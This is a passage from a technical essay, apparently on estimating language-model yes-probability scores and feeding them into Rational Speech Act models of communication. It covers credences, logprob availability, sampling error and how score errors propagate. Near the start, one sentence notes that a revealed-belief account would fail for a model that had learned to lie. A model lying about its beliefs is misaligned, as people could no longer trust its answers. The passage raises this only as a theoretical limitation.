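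Hofweber and colleagues raise the objection that raters reward what they believe to be true, which is not always what is true. They reply that human perception raises similar problems, since it may connect us only to how things appear, but they leave the matter open. Their account is also limited to revealed belief, which is belief shown in answers to questions, so it would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

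On this account, incoherent scores can still be credences. The rule that cr(p) and cr(not p) should add up to 1 is a standard of rationality, and a believer can fall short of it. The case for the standard rests on accuracy. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances between credences and the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Suppose a model scores "The desk is red" at 0.3 and "The desk is not red" at 0.2. Adding 0.25 to each makes them sum to 1 and improves the Brier score whichever sentence is true:

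| Credences | Brier score if the desk is red | Brier score if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth however the facts turn out, and that coherent credences cannot be improved in this way. The argument applies only to something that aims at the truth, so Hofweber and colleagues do not apply it to models trained purely to predict text.

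They also point out that incoherence in an actual model is hard to interpret. The model learned from text that contradicts itself, so two conflicting scores might be a failure of rationality or an accurate reflection of that text. Telling these apart would require training a model on text whose consistency is known.

Li and colleagues' results don't refute the definition if incoherence is a fault in the believer, but the effects of wording are harder to reconcile with it. The definition uses one question, "Is it the case that p?", and the insurance study found that equivalent questions often produced opposite verdicts. If a model has a single credence in p, at most one of the conflicting yes-probability ratios can equal it, and the definition gives no reason why it should be the ratio for this question.

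RSA's meaning function needs a number that tracks the literal truth of descriptions, and a language model could reliably provide one even if it has no beliefs. If the model does have credences, they might still be the wrong quantity. A judge could be completely certain that a 145 cm desk is a borderline case of "large", and the meaning function would need the degree to which the word fits the desk rather than the judge's certainty.

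## Estimating the score without usable token probabilities

Many commercial interfaces no longer return the token probabilities needed to compute the yes-probability ratio. A separate problem is that when a model reasons before answering, the probabilities depend on the particular reasoning it wrote. The usual substitutes are to ask the same question many times and count the answers, or to ask the model for a number.

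### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return

Programs request token probabilities through a setting called "logprobs" (log-probabilities). As of 25 November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove this setting unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so those two give no token probabilities.

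Turning reasoning off changes the model's judgments, though. In *Assertion and Belief*, reasoning made every model family less likely to accept Moorean sentences, but the size of the effect varied widely between families. A ratio measured with reasoning off may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's judgments with reasoning on.

The probabilities can also be incomplete. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user found that GPT-5.2 returned the probability of the token it had written, but requesting the two most probable tokens caused a server error. A single probability still puts bounds on the ratio. If the model wrote "Yes" with a probability of 0.95, "No" can have at most 0.05, so the ratio is between 0.95 and 1. If the probability was 0.60, the ratio is between 0.60 and 1, which is a much less useful range.

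Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's software call its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, as of 24 November 2026, this layer ignores requests for token probabilities and always leaves their field in the response empty. The program receives no error message, so a researcher has to check whether the probabilities were returned. The page does not cover token probabilities in Anthropic's own interface.

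Google announced token probabilities on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* in July 2025, but later withdrew them. Users in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that token probabilities had stopped working overnight. When J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug, the reply was that the interface was working as intended and that the 3.X models no longer return token probabilities. That exchange is undated, but it took place no earlier than 21 July 2026, when Gemini 3.6 Flash came out.

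J_Kvt could still get probabilities from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google has sent requests for that model to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite since 1 December 2026, so those probabilities are probably no longer available either. Google's Gemini Decision 1, released on 11 November, might be an alternative. Google advertises that it makes calibrated yes-or-no decisions without writing any text, although a calibrated score is not necessarily a degree of truth.

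Some interfaces hide the probabilities but let users add a constant to a token's logit, as Plaud and colleagues did for their threshold queries. If a researcher subtracts c from the logit of "Yes" at a temperature of 0, and the model must answer "Yes" or "No", it answers "Yes" only when the original log-odds are above c. Setting c to the midpoint of the possible range halves that range with each question, so ten questions narrow a range of −10 to 10 to a width of about 0.02. This works only when the model answers immediately, and Anthropic's compatibility layer ignores the added constant as well.

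### Why one reasoning trace is not enough

A researcher who can read every token probability of an open reasoning model still doesn't have the score, because each yes-probability ratio applies only to the chain of thought, or trace, before it. *Assertion and Belief* gives this as a reason not to use token probabilities with reasoning models.

The overall yes-probability is an average over all the traces the model could have written:

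P(Yes) = Σ P(z) · P(Yes | z)

Here z is a trace, P(z) is the probability that the model writes it, P(Yes | z) is the probability of "Yes" after that trace, and the sum covers every possible trace. Suppose a model has to judge whether a desk 145 cm wide is large, and its reasoning can go in three directions (the numbers are invented):

| What the trace does | P(z) | P(Yes given z) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
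| Compares the desk with the average desk | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.446 |
| Compares it with the other furniture in the room | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.245 |
| Compares it with an executive desk | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.70 |

The overall value is 0.70, but a researcher who runs the model once will see 0.99, 0.98 or 0.02, none of which shows that the case is borderline. Lowering the temperature to 0 doesn't help, because the model then produces the same trace every time.

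The formula assumes that the model always ends with "Yes" or "No". If some traces end in a refusal or in "partly", the equivalent of the ratio is the average P(Yes) divided by the average of P(Yes) + P(No).

### Asking many times and counting

The simplest estimate of this average is to ask the question n times, with fresh reasoning each time, and divide the number of "Yes" answers by the number of "Yes" and "No" answers together. If every reply is "Yes" or "No" and the true value is p, the standard error, or typical size of the estimate's error, is

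√(p(1 − p) / n)

| True value | Standard error with 20 samples | Samples for an error of 0.05 | Samples for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.11 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 84 | 2,100 |
| 0.90 | 0.07 | 36 | 900 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 4 | 99 |

Because the error shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many samples. Even small errors matter when the true value is 0.99, because an error of 0.01 is as large as the gap between 0.99 and 1. Four samples would nearly always all be "Yes", and a true value of 0.999 would give that result about as often.

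Low scores raise the same problem. If 20 attempts produce no "Yes", the true value could still be as high as about 0.14, since a model with that value would answer "No" 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. The raw estimate would be exactly 0, which a meaning function should not return. Adding half an answer to each side changes the estimate to (k + 0.5) / (n + 1) for k "Yes" answers in n attempts, which gives 0.024 here. This avoids the zero, but every description with no "Yes" answers in 20 attempts still gets the same score.

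Sampling also depends on settings that users increasingly can't control. One of them, top-p, keeps only the most probable tokens that together cover a given share of the probability. On Claude 4.7 and later models, Anthropic's compatibility layer rejects any top-p other than 0.99 and any temperature below 1. If "No" has a probability of 0.995 after some trace, a top-p of 0.99 discards "Yes", so the model will never write it. According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore custom temperature and top-p values. Counts from these models therefore reflect Google's chosen settings and may differ from the models' unmodified probabilities.

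Repeated sampling is expensive compared with a single pass. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Assume a prompt of 300 tokens and 500 tokens of reasoning per answer. The 497 description-object pairs in Jian and Siddharth's first assembled set would then cost:

| Method | Cost per pair | Cost for 497 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One pass with a one-token answer | $0.003 | $1.50 |
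| 20 samples with reasoning | $0.56 | $280 |
| 900 samples with reasoning | $25.20 | $12,500 |

GPT-6 Astra doesn't offer the first option, which is included for comparison. At the prices Releasebot gives, Gemini 4 Hydrogen costs 15% as much per token as GPT-6 Astra, but the cost ratios between the methods are the same.

A study that needs only an average across many cases can use far fewer samples per case. *Assertion and Belief* asked whether each sentence made sense in five wordings and averaged the answers over 200 propositions, or 1,000 answers for each type of sentence. Five answers per proposition are enough for such an average, but they would give only a very rough score for a single sentence, which is what a meaning function needs. The standard error would be 0.13 at a true value of 0.9, and part of the variation would come from the wording.

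If the token probabilities are readable, one can average the ratios from several traces instead of counting verdicts. Counting has random error from both the trace the model writes and the answer it draws at the end. Averaging the ratios removes the error from the drawn answer, so in theory it is never worse than counting, but how much it helps depends on how decisive the traces are. In the desk example, where each trace ends with a ratio near 0 or 1, averaging reduces the standard error with 20 traces only from 0.103 to 0.099. If half of the traces ended at 0.6 and half at 0.8, it would reduce the standard error from 0.102 to 0.022, and counting would need 420 samples to match that.

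Müller and colleagues found that the final probabilities of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were more spread out than those of gpt-oss and Magistral, so averaging should help more with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Each ratio has to come from a new trace, because asking for the verdict 20 times after the same trace only measures that trace more precisely.

### Asking for a number

Asking the model to state a number takes a single call and works with any interface. The best-known defect of this method is rounding, which varies widely between models. Michael and colleagues measured this rounding with LifeEval, a test whose correct probabilities come from US life tables. The prompt gives a person's sex and a minimum age they have reached. The model guesses their age at death and states how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

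| Model | Stated values that were multiples of 5% | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99% | 0.063 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 90% | 0.040 |
| o3 | 70% | 0.029 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29% | 0.031 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18% | 0.025 |
| Average of six models without built-in reasoning | 91% | 0.150 |

A model that chose whole percentages with no preference for round numbers would give a multiple of 5 about 20% of the time, so Gemini 2.5 Pro shows no sign of rounding. The reasoning models' stated values also followed the actual probabilities more closely, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Those included small and older models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. All of the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

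Rounding a value to the nearest 5% changes it by at most 0.025, well below the standard error of 20 samples in the middle of the scale. Counting 20 answers can only produce multiples of 5% anyway. Rounding matters more near the ends, where it erases the important difference between 0.01 and 0.001.

A stated number also comes from a single trace, so it can change when the researcher asks again. One trace might judge the desk by an executive standard and lead to 0.2, while another might use a different standard and lead to 0.9. But a model can also weigh both standards in one trace and write 0.7, which a yes-or-no verdict doesn't allow. If stated numbers vary less than verdicts, averaging them would take far fewer samples than counting verdicts. *Assertion and Belief* used ratings from 0 to 10 to compare speakers and listeners and averaged them over 50 propositions, partly because token probabilities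 were not available for every model.

Michael and colleagues compared stated numbers with token probabilities, but not for any of the five reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 did not return token probabilities, and DeepSeek's were unusable. In the models they did compare, token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence. They did not include repeated sampling in the comparison. Researchers could run a fuller test on an open reasoning model by averaging the ratio over several hundred traces for each description, then checking which smaller sample comes closest to that average: 20 verdicts, five averaged ratios or five stated numbers.

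### Getting the same score twice

Even a fixed open model that answers immediately may not return exactly the same ratio each time. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of a sum can change its total. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding 1 + 1 first gives 258. Software usually keeps running totals at higher precision, which makes the discrepancies much smaller, but a model performs billions of additions per token. The order can depend on the hardware and on the batch, the group of requests a server processes together, so the same prompt may get slightly different logits when the server is busy than when it is quiet.

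For a direct answer, the effect is usually small. A change of 0.05 in the log-odds would move a ratio of 0.50 to 0.51 and a ratio of 0.99 to 0.9905. Reasoning can amplify the effect. If two words are almost equally likely early in the trace, a tiny difference can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the reasoning may lead to the opposite verdict. This can happen even at temperature 0.

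Compressing a model's weights causes a different kind of error. To save memory, people often store each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 (quantization), which in effect produces a slightly different model. That model may return the same ratio on every run, so repeating the question won't reveal the error. Two companies that host the same open model may compress it differently, so a researcher who switches between them should first compare their ratios on a sample of descriptions.

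Commercial models can change without any change to the program that calls them. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and on 8 October it began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The name "gemini-flash-latest" pointed to Gemini 3 Flash Preview from 21 January and to Gemini 3.5 Flash from 19 May. Google announced these changes in its release notes, but a program that kept using the same name would have continued to run and returned scores from a new model. Anthropic's compatibility layer gives users little help in detecting such changes. It ignores the seed, a number meant to make random draws repeatable, and leaves empty the field that OpenAI's format reserves for identifying the system behind a reply.

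One safeguard is to keep a fixed set of control descriptions and score them again with each new batch of work. When the scores come from sampling, a single description is too noisy to reveal an update reliably. With a true value of 0.9 and 20 samples each time, two estimates typically differ by about 0.09 by chance, so a fall from 19 "Yes" answers to 16 is weak evidence of an update. With 100 such descriptions, the standard error of the average change is about 0.01, and a shift of 0.03 would stand out. Some scores may rise while others fall, which can cancel out in the average, so the individual changes are worth checking too.

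## How errors in the ratio pass into a model of communication

In the RSA equations, M(u, o) can be any score between 0 and 1, whether it comes from a yes-probability ratio, a count of verdicts or a stated number. All of these scores contain errors, which the equations may cancel, shrink or enlarge depending on the kind of error.

### Which errors cancel

Written out with its denominator, the literal listener's formula is

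L(o | u) = M(u, o) · P(o) / Σ M(u, o′) · P(o′)

where the sum covers every object o′ in the scene. Suppose that "small thing" should score 0.90 for each of two small desks and 0.05 for a large chair, but a judge that dislikes the word "thing" gives 0.45, 0.45 and 0.025. The factor of one half appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The listener picks each desk with probability 0.49 in both cases.

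In the furniture test, Jian and Siddharth's model often rejected true descriptions that contained "thing". If it lowered the scores of "a grey thing" by the same factor for every object in the scene, the RSA predictions were unaffected, but if it accepted the phrase for a grey sofa and rejected it for a grey desk, they were worse. Accuracy figures can't distinguish these cases, because they count each description-object pair separately.

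A yes-bias does not cancel, because it raises low scores by a larger factor than high ones. A floor, a small positive score that a judge gives to plainly false descriptions, does not cancel either. Suppose a scene has seven objects, and true descriptions score 0.90 while false ones score 0.05. If a description fits only the target, the listener should pick the target with certainty, but the probability is 0.90 / (0.90 + 6 × 0.05) = 0.75. If a description fits three objects, each should have a probability of 0.33 and gets 0.31. The floor therefore distorts the results most for the most precise descriptions, and the distortion grows with the number of objects. In a scene of 100 objects, the listener would pick the target only 15% of the time from a description that fits nothing else.

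### The three-object room with imperfect scores

Uneven scores among the objects that a description does fit cause a different problem. Take the room with a small red desk, a small yellow desk and a large red chair, and suppose a judge gives these invented scores:

| Description | Red desk | Yellow desk | Red chair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red thing" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| "small thing" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.85 |
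| "desk" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.85 |
| "chair" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so a test against yes-or-no labels at that threshold would find no errors.

Let the three objects be equally likely beforehand, and leave out the cost of length. The literal listener picks the red desk with probability 0.90 / 1.55 = 0.58 after "red thing", 0.49 after "small thing" or "desk", and 0.05 after "chair". With exact scores of 0 and 1, the first three probabilities would all be 0.50 and the last would be 0. The pragmatic speaker who means the red desk raises these probabilities to the power α and rescales them to add up to 1:

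| Description | Exact scores, any α above 0 | Judge's scores, α = 1 | Judge's scores, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red thing" | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| "small thing" | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| "desk" | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| "chair" | 0 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |

The judge's scores distort the speaker's choices in two ways. The speaker favors "red thing" over two descriptions it should rate equally, and it occasionally calls a desk a chair.

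The lead of "red thing" has nothing to do with its score for the red desk, which is the same 0.90 that the other two descriptions have. It comes from the chair, which should also score 0.90 for "red thing" but scores 0.60. This makes the phrase look better at singling out the desk than it is. A formula in *Assertion and Belief* separates the two influences. When all objects are equally likely,

ln L(o | u) = ln M(u, o) − ln Σ M(u, o′)

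The first term measures how true the description is of the target, and the second measures how widely it applies. A mistake about another object affects only the second term, where a low score for that object makes the speaker more likely to use the description. The second term also partly offsets the low score of "chair" for the red desk. That score is 18 times lower than the score of "desk", but the total for "chair" is lower too, so the speaker is only about ten times less likely to use "chair" than "desk".

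Raising α makes the first distortion worse and nearly removes the second. The speaker's odds between two descriptions are the ratio of their listener probabilities raised to the power α. For "red thing" against "desk", the correct odds are 1 at every α, but the model gives 1.19 at α = 1, 1.70 at α = 3 and 5.9 at α = 10. At α = 10, the speaker says "red thing" about 75% of the time. For "chair" against "desk", the correct odds are 0, and the model's odds fall from 0.10 at α = 1 to 0.0009 at α = 3. A higher α makes the less likely description of a pair even less likely, which is an improvement only if the speaker should avoid that description.

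At α = 1, the speaker can often say something false when many of the available descriptions are false. In the first assembled set of the furniture test, 16 of the 71 descriptions fit any given target and 55 do not. If each true description led the listener to the target with probability 0.30 and each false one with probability 0.03, the speaker would say something false 26% of the time. At α = 3, the figure would be 0.3%.

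A high α is also risky because it can turn a small difference in the literal listener's probabilities into a strong preference. In Degen and colleagues' table for the small blue pin, those probabilities differ by only 0.02 between "small" and "small blue". With α at 1 and no penalty for length, the speaker uses the two descriptions about equally often (20% and 21%). With α at 30, the speaker says "small blue" 79% of the time and "small" 21%. Degen and colleagues intend this, because speakers in an earlier experiment added the unnecessary colour word about 79% of the time. But an error in the scores could produce the same kind of preference. If the judge in the three-object room scored the yellow desk at 0.83 for "small thing" instead of 0.90, a speaker with α at 30 who means the red desk would use "small thing" about three times as often as "desk".

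The errors also affect the pragmatic listener, which reasons about this speaker. When α is 3 and the listener hears "red thing", it gives the red desk a probability of 75% with exact scores and 86% with the judge's scores. When α is 1, these probabilities are 50% and 53%, but with the judge's scores the listener also gives the yellow desk a probability of 4.5%.

Fitting α to human choices can hide some of these errors. If a floor makes the model produce too many false descriptions, the fit will favour a higher α, which then exaggerates any unevenness among the true ones. Scontras and colleagues advise against reading much into the value of α, and treat the need for an odd value as a sign that something else in the model is wrong. Modellers sometimes also add rounds of speakers and listeners reasoning about each other, and many consider these interchangeable with a higher α. *A Rate-Distortion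 view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) disputes this, showing that α sets the balance between an utterance's usefulness and one measure of the speaker's effort, and that each extra round improves the combination of the two without necessarily maximising usefulness.

If the rounds continue indefinitely, more errors cancel. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (2018) proves that the outcome then depends only on the cross ratios of the score table. For two descriptions and two objects, the cross ratio is

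M(u₁, o₁) · M(u₂, o₂) / (M(u₁, o₂) · M(u₂, o₁))

For "red thing" and "chair" with the red desk and the red chair, the cross ratio is 0.90 × 0.95 / (0.60 × 0.05) = 28.5. Halving every score for one description leaves this unchanged, and so does halving every score for one object, which would not cancel in a single round. The judge's mistake about the chair does not cancel, because it affects only one score. With the correct 0.90 in place of 0.60, the cross ratio would be 19. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) reports that the outcome also varies continuously with the scores, so a sufficiently small error changes it only slightly. Jian and Siddharth's speaker reasons for only one round, so it lacks this extra protection.

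### Counting an implication twice

If a judge's score already reflects what a speaker would imply or could properly assert, and not just what is literally true, RSA applies the same pragmatic inference a second time.

In the three-object room, pragmatic reasoning from exact scores with α at 3 gives the red desk 75% after "red thing". Now suppose the judge has already made the inference and scores "red thing" at 0.75 for the red desk and 0.25 for the red chair, with every other score exact:

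| Step | Literal scores | Scores that already include the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener picks the red desk after "red thing" | 50% | 75% |
| Speaker who means the red desk says "red thing" | 33% | 63% |
| Speaker who means the red chair says "red thing" | 11% | 1.5% |
| Pragmatic listener picks the red desk after "red thing" | 75% | 98% |

The judge's scores were already the right final answer, but RSA turned a sensible 75% into near certainty. The listener still prefers the right object, so a comparison that only checks which object ranks first would miss this error. Detecting it takes graded human judgements.

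A test that takes less work is to score "red thing" for the chair twice, once with only the chair in the prompt and once with the other furniture also listed. The literal truth of the phrase doesn't depend on the other objects, so a lower score in the second case suggests that the judge is comparing alternatives. The test would miss implications that depend on general habits of speech, such as taking "some" to mean "not all".

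### Zeros and very small scores

Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025) prove in *(RSA)²* that if the meaning function M(u, o) is exactly 0, the pragmatic listener never interprets u as o. The literal listener never picks o after u, so for any α above 0, a speaker who means o never says u. The pragmatic listener multiplies this speaker's probability of saying u by the prior, and the product is 0 however likely o was beforehand. Standard RSA therefore interprets "The weather is amazing" literally, even when someone says it in a blizzard.

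The same thing happens in *Assertion and Belief* when Robin reads from the worksheet although the gate is open. "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" is then false, so the standard speaker never says it here, and a listener who reasons about that speaker never considers that Robin might be reading aloud. To let a speaker who is reading aloud say the sentence, the paper replaces only the first term of the speaker's formula, ln M(u, o), with a rule about what the speaker's act permits. The second term still uses literal truth.

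A reading with a small positive score can still come out as the most likely one if its prior is high enough. The literal listener's odds between two readings are the ratio of their scores times the ratio of their priors. Suppose "The weather is amazing" scores 1 for amazing weather and 0.001 for terrible weather, and a blizzard makes terrible weather 9,999 times as likely beforehand. The odds are then about 10 to 1 in favour of terrible weather, a probability of 91%. After one round of pragmatic reasoning with α at 1 and two possible utterances ("amazing" and "terrible"), that probability rises above 99.9%.

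With a floor of 0.001, a false reading has to be 1,000 times as likely beforehand as the true one to match it. With a floor of 0.05, it only has to be 20 times as likely, so an ordinary difference in priors could override the literal meaning. A uniform floor also contains no information about irony, because it gives every false reading the same value and only the prior distinguishes between them.

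Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues make the choice less arbitrary by giving each rhetorical strategy its own meaning function. For statements about prices, the hyperbole function returns 1 when the stated price is more than $10 above the real one, and 0.001 otherwise. Literal statements, understatement and rounding have similar functions. The listener interprets the statement under each strategy and averages the results. Its predictions differed from people's interpretations by 0.047 on average, close to the 0.044 of an older model that represents the speaker's feelings about the price. One weakness was that the four strategies had equal weight. "The kettle costs 51 dollars" is almost certainly literal, but the listener also gave some probability to much higher prices because the statement might be an understatement.

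### Asking about all the meanings at once

Yes-or-no questions require a separate judgement for every pair of a description and an object, and any unevenness between those judgements distorts the listener's probabilities. One alternative is to show the language model all the objects or meanings together and read off the listener's probabilities directly. This loses nothing that RSA needs, because dividing L(o | u) by the prior P(o) gives M(u, o) up to a constant for each utterance, and that constant cancels.

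Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in their tests with language models. In one story, a teacher says of a pupil who did badly in an exam, "This one is really sharp." The model chooses between four numbered meanings, including "The student is smart" and "The student is not very clever". The researchers took the model's probabilities for the four option numbers and rescaled them to add up to 1. Because models can favour an option for its position, the researchers shuffled the options ten times and averaged the results. They also asked the model whether the speaker was being sincere and, to get the prior, how likely each meaning was without the remark.

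The test set had 25 ironic stories and 25 literal ones. The table shows the average probability of the correct meaning. The last column shows the results when the researchers replaced the prior over meanings with equal probabilities.

| Version | Literal listener | Pragmatic listener | Pragmatic listener, equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RSA | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| (RSA)², both strategies weighted by probability | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
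| (RSA)², likelier strategy only | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.51 |

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues conclude that most of the pragmatic listener's gain came from the prior, not from reasoning about the speaker. Their figures support a stronger conclusion, since without the prior the pragmatic listener did far worse than the literal one. They attribute this to the 50 alternative remarks that a second model generated for each story. Many were paraphrases of the correct meaning, such as "Her scores were well below average". A speaker with so many good ways to express that meaning seldom chooses any particular one, so the listener assigns the meaning less probability when it hears the actual remark, and would do so even with an accurate meaning function.

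The version with the best overall score did worse than the standard literal listener on sincere remarks because it often interpreted them as ironic. In literal stories, it gave the correct meaning 0.77, compared with 0.95 for the standard literal listener. In ironic stories, it scored above 0.8, compared with 0.48.

Multiple choice removes yes-bias, because no option is a "Yes". It also puts the meanings in one distribution, so their scores are on a common scale. But it doesn't necessarily take fewer questions. The first assembled furniture set would need 497 yes-or-no questions, or 710 multiple-choice ones with ten shuffles for each of its 71 descriptions. Multiple-choice probabilities also always add up to 1, so they don't show when a description fits nothing in the scene. If "the green one" has a yes-probability ratio of 0.02 for every object in a room without anything green, the low scores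 show the problem before the listener rescales them. A model that sees all the options can also compare them, which makes double counting more likely.

*On the Same Wavelength?* uses the language model's guesses in the party game as the literal listener. The researchers read the probability of each multiple of 5 from 0 to 100, so one prompt covers 21 possible meanings. They don't shuffle the options because the numbers have a natural order. However, they ask the model where the clue giver intended the clue to fall, which is a pragmatic question, so any inference the model makes in answering becomes part of the supposedly literal stage.

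When the model was guessing, RSA did not significantly improve its accuracy, even with better alternative clues. The average error of Qwen3 32B's pragmatic listener was 11.0 points with its own alternatives and 11.3 with those of a model an eighth of its size. The paper therefore suggests that overconfidence may be the cause, because rescaling changes little when nearly all the probability is on one number.

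RSA helped much more when the model had to give the clues. The researchers generated 32 candidates and weighted each by the probability that the model as listener would recover the target from it. The table shows how far listeners' guesses were from the target, on average, with clues from Qwen3 32B or from people:

| Listener | Without RSA | With RSA | Clues written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 9.9 |
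| Llama 3 70B | 15.2 | 9.9 | 8.5 |
| People | 15.5 | 11.9 | 9.0 |

The improvement is 6.7 points when Qwen judges its own clues and 3.6 when people judge them. Part of the difference may come from a model's preference for its own output, a risk the researchers mention. A gap would also be expected if the speaker chose clues that suit its own listener's errors, because people don't share those errors and would benefit less. A speaker built on the yes-probability ratio could have the same problem, which only a test with human listeners would reveal.

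Using a model directly as a listener can also give different results from building a listener out of the same model's answers as a speaker. In *Assertion and Belief*, the models ruled out the Moorean sentence in some situations when acting as speakers. As listeners, they still treated 2% to 34% of those situations as possible without reasoning, depending on the model family, and 27% to 58% with reasoning.

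A third design uses a hand-written literal meaning and takes only the background knowledge from the language model. Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025), in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to interpret statements such as "It cost $10,000" about a kettle. The models' direct answers correlated with human interpretations at only 0.37 to 0.53. The researchers then asked the same models how likely various prices were and whether a buyer would find them expensive, and put the answers into an RSA model. Its interpretations correlated with people's at more than 0.9. When the language models also supplied the speaker's word choices, the correlations fell to between 0.76 and 0.80, still well above the direct answers' correlations.

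These correlations benefited from a correction fitted to the human data. Tsvilodub and colleagues say they multiplied each predicted probability by a constant and rescaled, but the rescaling would have cancelled the constant. They also call the correction a power-law transformation, so they presumably raised each probability to a power. The fitted values were about 0.4, which, as exponents, would turn odds of 9 to 1 into about 2.5 to 1. The design works for prices because anyone can write down the literal meaning of "$50". It doesn't help with "a tiny green table", where modellers wanted a language model to supply the literal meaning.
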